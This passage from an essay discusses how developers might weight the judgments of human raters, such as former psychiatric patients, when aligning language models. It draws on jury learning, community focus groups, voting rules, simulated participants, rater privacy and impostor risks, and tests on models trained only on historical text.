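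A developer can test the factual parts of a rater's testimony. Former patients, relatives and doctors could predict how many people would avoid hospitals under the rule, and if the state adopted it, later figures would show whose predictions were closest. But a good forecaster may be a poor moral judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) observes that a rater may be very reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others, so a weight based on answers to one kind shouldn't automatically apply to another.

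Consistency is a weaker test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using inconsistency in raters' answers to check whether their stated preferences are valid. If a rater approves of the rule and later rejects a reworded version of it, the developer has learned little from either answer. But eugenicists were consistent for decades, so passing the test doesn't show that a rater is right. A rater might also fail because they found the question difficult, which could be a sign of good judgment.

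Experience doesn't always change ratings in the direction a developer would expect. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), general users and therapists compared answers written by licensed therapists with answers from language models. People with more than ten years' experience of therapy rated one of the models more favorably. They may have recognized good advice or liked a familiar style. A developer who gave their ratings extra weight, expecting them to be stricter, would have ended up with more favorable ratings for that model.

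The weights for a moral verdict therefore have to rest on an argument for why certain people are likely to judge the question well. The developer should state that argument, use modest weights, and report whether weighting everyone equally would have changed the verdict.

### Jury learning and community panels

Machine learning researchers have tried parts of this procedure. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that lets the people who run a system decide whose judgments it should follow. The researchers used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280, to train a model that predicts how every person in the pool would rate a new comment. A moderator then specified a jury of twelve by gender, race and politics. The system filled the seats with matching people from the pool, predicted their ratings and combined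 them. It repeated this with 100 different juries to reduce the influence of chance.

Allocating jury seats weights votes. If former patients are one in thirty of the pool and get four of the twelve seats, they have ten times the influence they would have on a random jury. Gordon and colleagues also let the jury vary with the subject, for example by reserving six seats for women when a comment mentioned the MeToo movement.

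Their predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard system that made one prediction for everybody. The improvement was largest for Black raters, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that used raters' groups but not their individual identities had an average error of 0.81. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the improvement, which fits later findings that demographic traits predict individual ratings poorly.

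Gordon and colleagues tested the idea with 18 moderators of online communities, 16 of whom designed usable juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool, and they changed about 14% of the decisions on whether a comment was toxic. The changes were concentrated among comments on which raters disagreed most. These results show that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The jurors also never saw the comments being judged, so a group that had changed its mind since the original survey could not have said so.

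For *STELA* (2024), Bergman, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans who were women, Latino, African American or Southeast Asian. Participants read chatbot conversations that were neither harmless nor obviously offensive, rated whether the chatbot's replies were appropriate, discussed them for 90 minutes and rated them again. Two of the researchers turned the comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

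In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked a chatbot about a scholarship. The chatbot replied that after five years in the industry he was no longer "considered underprivileged." Participants objected that it had concluded this from very little information and might discourage someone from applying.

The researchers sorted the participants' rules into categories and compared them with rules that developers wrote for three chatbots. Between 30% and 73% of the developers' classifications concerned avoiding harm, compared with 11% of the participants'. Impartiality made up 21% of the participants' classifications and at most 4% of the developers'. The participants had no rules about human rights, but the conversations they discussed were mostly about prejudice and stereotypes, so this doesn't show that they cared little about human rights. A panel on psychiatric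 treatment could be misled in the same way if the developer showed it only cases of violent patients. Bergman and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking the first group from each community what the examples had missed and adding those themes for the second group.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) applied this approach to health chatbots. Community members helped collect the data, and the researchers also worked with health experts to decide what the evaluation should measure. That combination would suit the psychiatric rule, because former patients can say whether a chatbot's advice would frighten people away from treatment, and a pharmacologist can say whether it describes a drug's side effects correctly.

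### Voting rules and fixed weights

The choice of voting rule can matter as much as the choice of raters. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same 23 rankings of three options. They propose that developers gather rankings from a jury for each question and combine them by an explicit rule, so that outsiders can see how the system settled a disagreement. Standard training also combines rankings, but in a way that is much harder to inspect.

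Raters who know that their answers will affect the system may exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people scoring an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it 6, and the third honestly thinks it deserves 3. The average would be 5, but the third person can pull it down to 4 by giving the answer a 0. Using the median would prevent this, because the middle score is 6 either way. But the median has a serious drawback here, which is that honest low scores from a minority may also have no effect. If eight members of the public score an answer 6 and three former patients honestly score it 0, the median is still 6.

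Later proposals try to write stakes into the rule itself. *The Last Vote* (2025) divides people with an interest in a language model into seven groups, including affected communities, technical experts and industry representatives. Each group k gets a score u<sub>k</sub> that depends partly on its expertise and on the impact of the system on it. The formula converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

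w<sub>k</sub> = e<sup>u<sub>k</sub></sup> / (e<sup>u<sub>1</sub></sup> + … + e<sup>u<sub>7</sub></sup>)

If all groups score equally, each has a weight of 14%. If affected communities score one unit higher than the others, their weight rises to 31%, and at two units higher it rises to 55%. A developer could therefore give them a minority or a majority of the influence just by changing how heavily impact counts in the score. The formula makes this choice visible but doesn't justify any particular setting. It also treats affected communities as one group, although former patients and their parents may want opposite things.

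The developer of the psychiatric chatbot should fix each group's weight before looking at any answers, rather than let a language model decide the weights as it judges them. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) tested the second approach by having a model judge different answers to the same question. The model's weights changed from one answer to the next, although the importance of each group shouldn't. With two groups, the changes shifted an answer's score by 2.6% of the normal spread between answers on average, and with eight groups by 14.4%. The shift was much larger for the worst-affected answers. Fixing the weights first also makes it harder to adjust them until the preferred answer wins.

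Some disagreements don't need a common answer. CIP's *Community Models* describes a process that lets any group write principles for an open language model. It grew out of an earlier project in which CIP and the AI company Anthropic trained a version of Claude on principles chosen by a representative sample of Americans. A patients' organization could use such a process to build a chatbot that explains the rule from the organization's point of view. But a separate chatbot for each group wouldn't settle what the state should do, because the same rule would apply to every group. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the wider field, including proofs that some standard training methods violate conditions a reasonable voting rule should meet.

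### Simulated patients

A developer who can't find enough former patients could ask a language model to answer as one. In *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson tested this kind of substitution with four models from 2023 and 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They asked some people to speak for their own group and others to imitate that group, then checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or the imitators'.

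When asked what life is like for a member of the group, models imitating people with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to the group's own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons. When GPT-4 was told to answer as a person with impaired vision, its opinion on immigration began with a remark that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues think this happens because the texts that models learn from seldom identify their authors' backgrounds. When a text does mention a group, an outsider may well have written it. This is a particular worry when models imitate psychiatric patients, because doctors, journalists and relatives have written so much about them.

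The models also gave less varied answers than real people. In 100 attempts at a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five possible positions for each group. Making the output more random didn't fix this, because GPT-4 began to produce nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. A developer who replaced former patients with a model would lose the disagreement that the procedure is meant to preserve.

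These models are old, and Wang and colleagues make no claims about systems whose training text identifies its authors. They also found little sign of the problem when models judged whether short messages were toxic. But in more recent tests on toxicity-style ratings, models have exaggerated differences between groups, so a system shouldn't be trusted just because it is newer.

A developer could still use simulated patients to find confusing wording in a questionnaire, or to think of objections that real patients could then accept or reject. Wang and colleagues also see a case for using them when the material would distress real participants. But the developer should keep the simulated answers out of the count.

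### Distress, privacy and false claims

Asking former patients to describe forced treatment may bring back one of the worst experiences of their lives. Bergman and colleagues left out the most toxic material, put warnings on the rest, made the questions about it optional and paid participants $75 an hour. A psychiatric panel would also need a trained person for participants to talk to afterward. But a developer should ask former patients before excluding them for their own protection, because otherwise other people would again be deciding what they can bear.

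Privacy is harder to protect because a scheme that weights people by experience has to record that experience, and a leaked file could lead to a former patient losing a job. Removing names isn't enough if only one person has a particular combination of age, town and diagnosis. Participants in the *STELA* groups identified themselves by two letters but appeared on video. Gordon and colleagues warn that attackers could recover sensitive details, such as sexual orientation, from the data behind a jury. A developer could reduce the risk by having a separate organization hold the medical details and confirm only that a rater qualifies.

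Good pay and extra weight also give people a reason to lie about their experience. The problem is worst when the group is small. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people have had involuntary treatment and all of them say so. If 1% of the other 990 falsely claim it, about 10 of the 20 people who qualify will be impostors.

The developer could ask for hospital records, but some former patients have none and others won't want to hand them over. A patients' group could vouch for its members instead, as abolitionists vouched for fugitives, though the group would then influence who gets heard. An easier safeguard is to ask about many experiences without revealing which one qualifies, and later ask for details that an impostor would probably get wrong. The developer also needs to stop one person from joining several times under different names. Conitzer and colleagues note that this problem is much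 more serious online than in a meeting where people raise their hands.

Developers can abuse the procedure. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that someone designing a jury could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and that a company could blame the jury for decisions it didn't want to defend. They recommend publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try different ones. Even well-meaning researchers choose participants partly for convenience. Bergman and colleagues picked their four communities because of their history of marginalization and because the researchers could recruit from them. The second criterion would exclude people on locked wards, who have the most direct experience of involuntary treatment.

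### Testing a scheme on historical cases

A developer could try a weighting scheme on old disputes such as sterilization before using it on new ones. But modern raters already know which side most people now condemn, and language models have that information in their training data. If they read patients' protests from the 1930s and rate the patients as right, the protests may not have affected the rating.

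Researchers have recently built language models that lack this hindsight by training them only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) used one trained on English writing published before 1930. Participants questioned the model and then predicted whether it would call each of twelve situations good, bad or neither. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes another such model and lists several more, with cutoffs as early as 1875. The 1913 model predicts later text less well, needing about 30% more information to encode writing from after 1913 than writing from before it. This is consistent with its training data containing little later text, although changes in style could also explain some of the difference.

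Models of this kind tend to reproduce the prejudices of published writers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes giving two models trained on pre-1918 Polish text a period phrase about "the Jewish question." The smaller one produced a stock antisemitic figure, a tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, though this was a single sample from a prompt that named the topic. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) similarly warns that a model trained on premodern Chinese texts reproduces their views on gender and social rank. Few people at the bottom of those societies could publish anything, so a model's verdict would mostly reflect what others thought of them.

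The pre-1930 model's prejudice is useful here because the test needs a model whose answers don't already match the patients' views. A researcher could ask it about California's sterilization law in three ways. In the first, the model would read only the promoters' case. In the second, it would also read objections from patients and their families. In the third, it would read the promoters' case and equally long objections from people the law did not affect. If the second version moved the model's answers closer to today's view than the third did, the affected people's testimony would have added something that outsiders' arguments lacked.

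The builders of these models mainly wanted to study history, language and knowledge cutoffs, so this would be a new experiment. One weakness is that the researcher would choose which letters to show the model, already knowing what happened later. Another is that the model might favor whichever text was most vivid. Including cases where affected people were probably mistaken would help detect this. For example, the researcher could show the model what the Chicago children told Helen Todd and see whether it recommended better schools or factory work for fourteen-year-olds.
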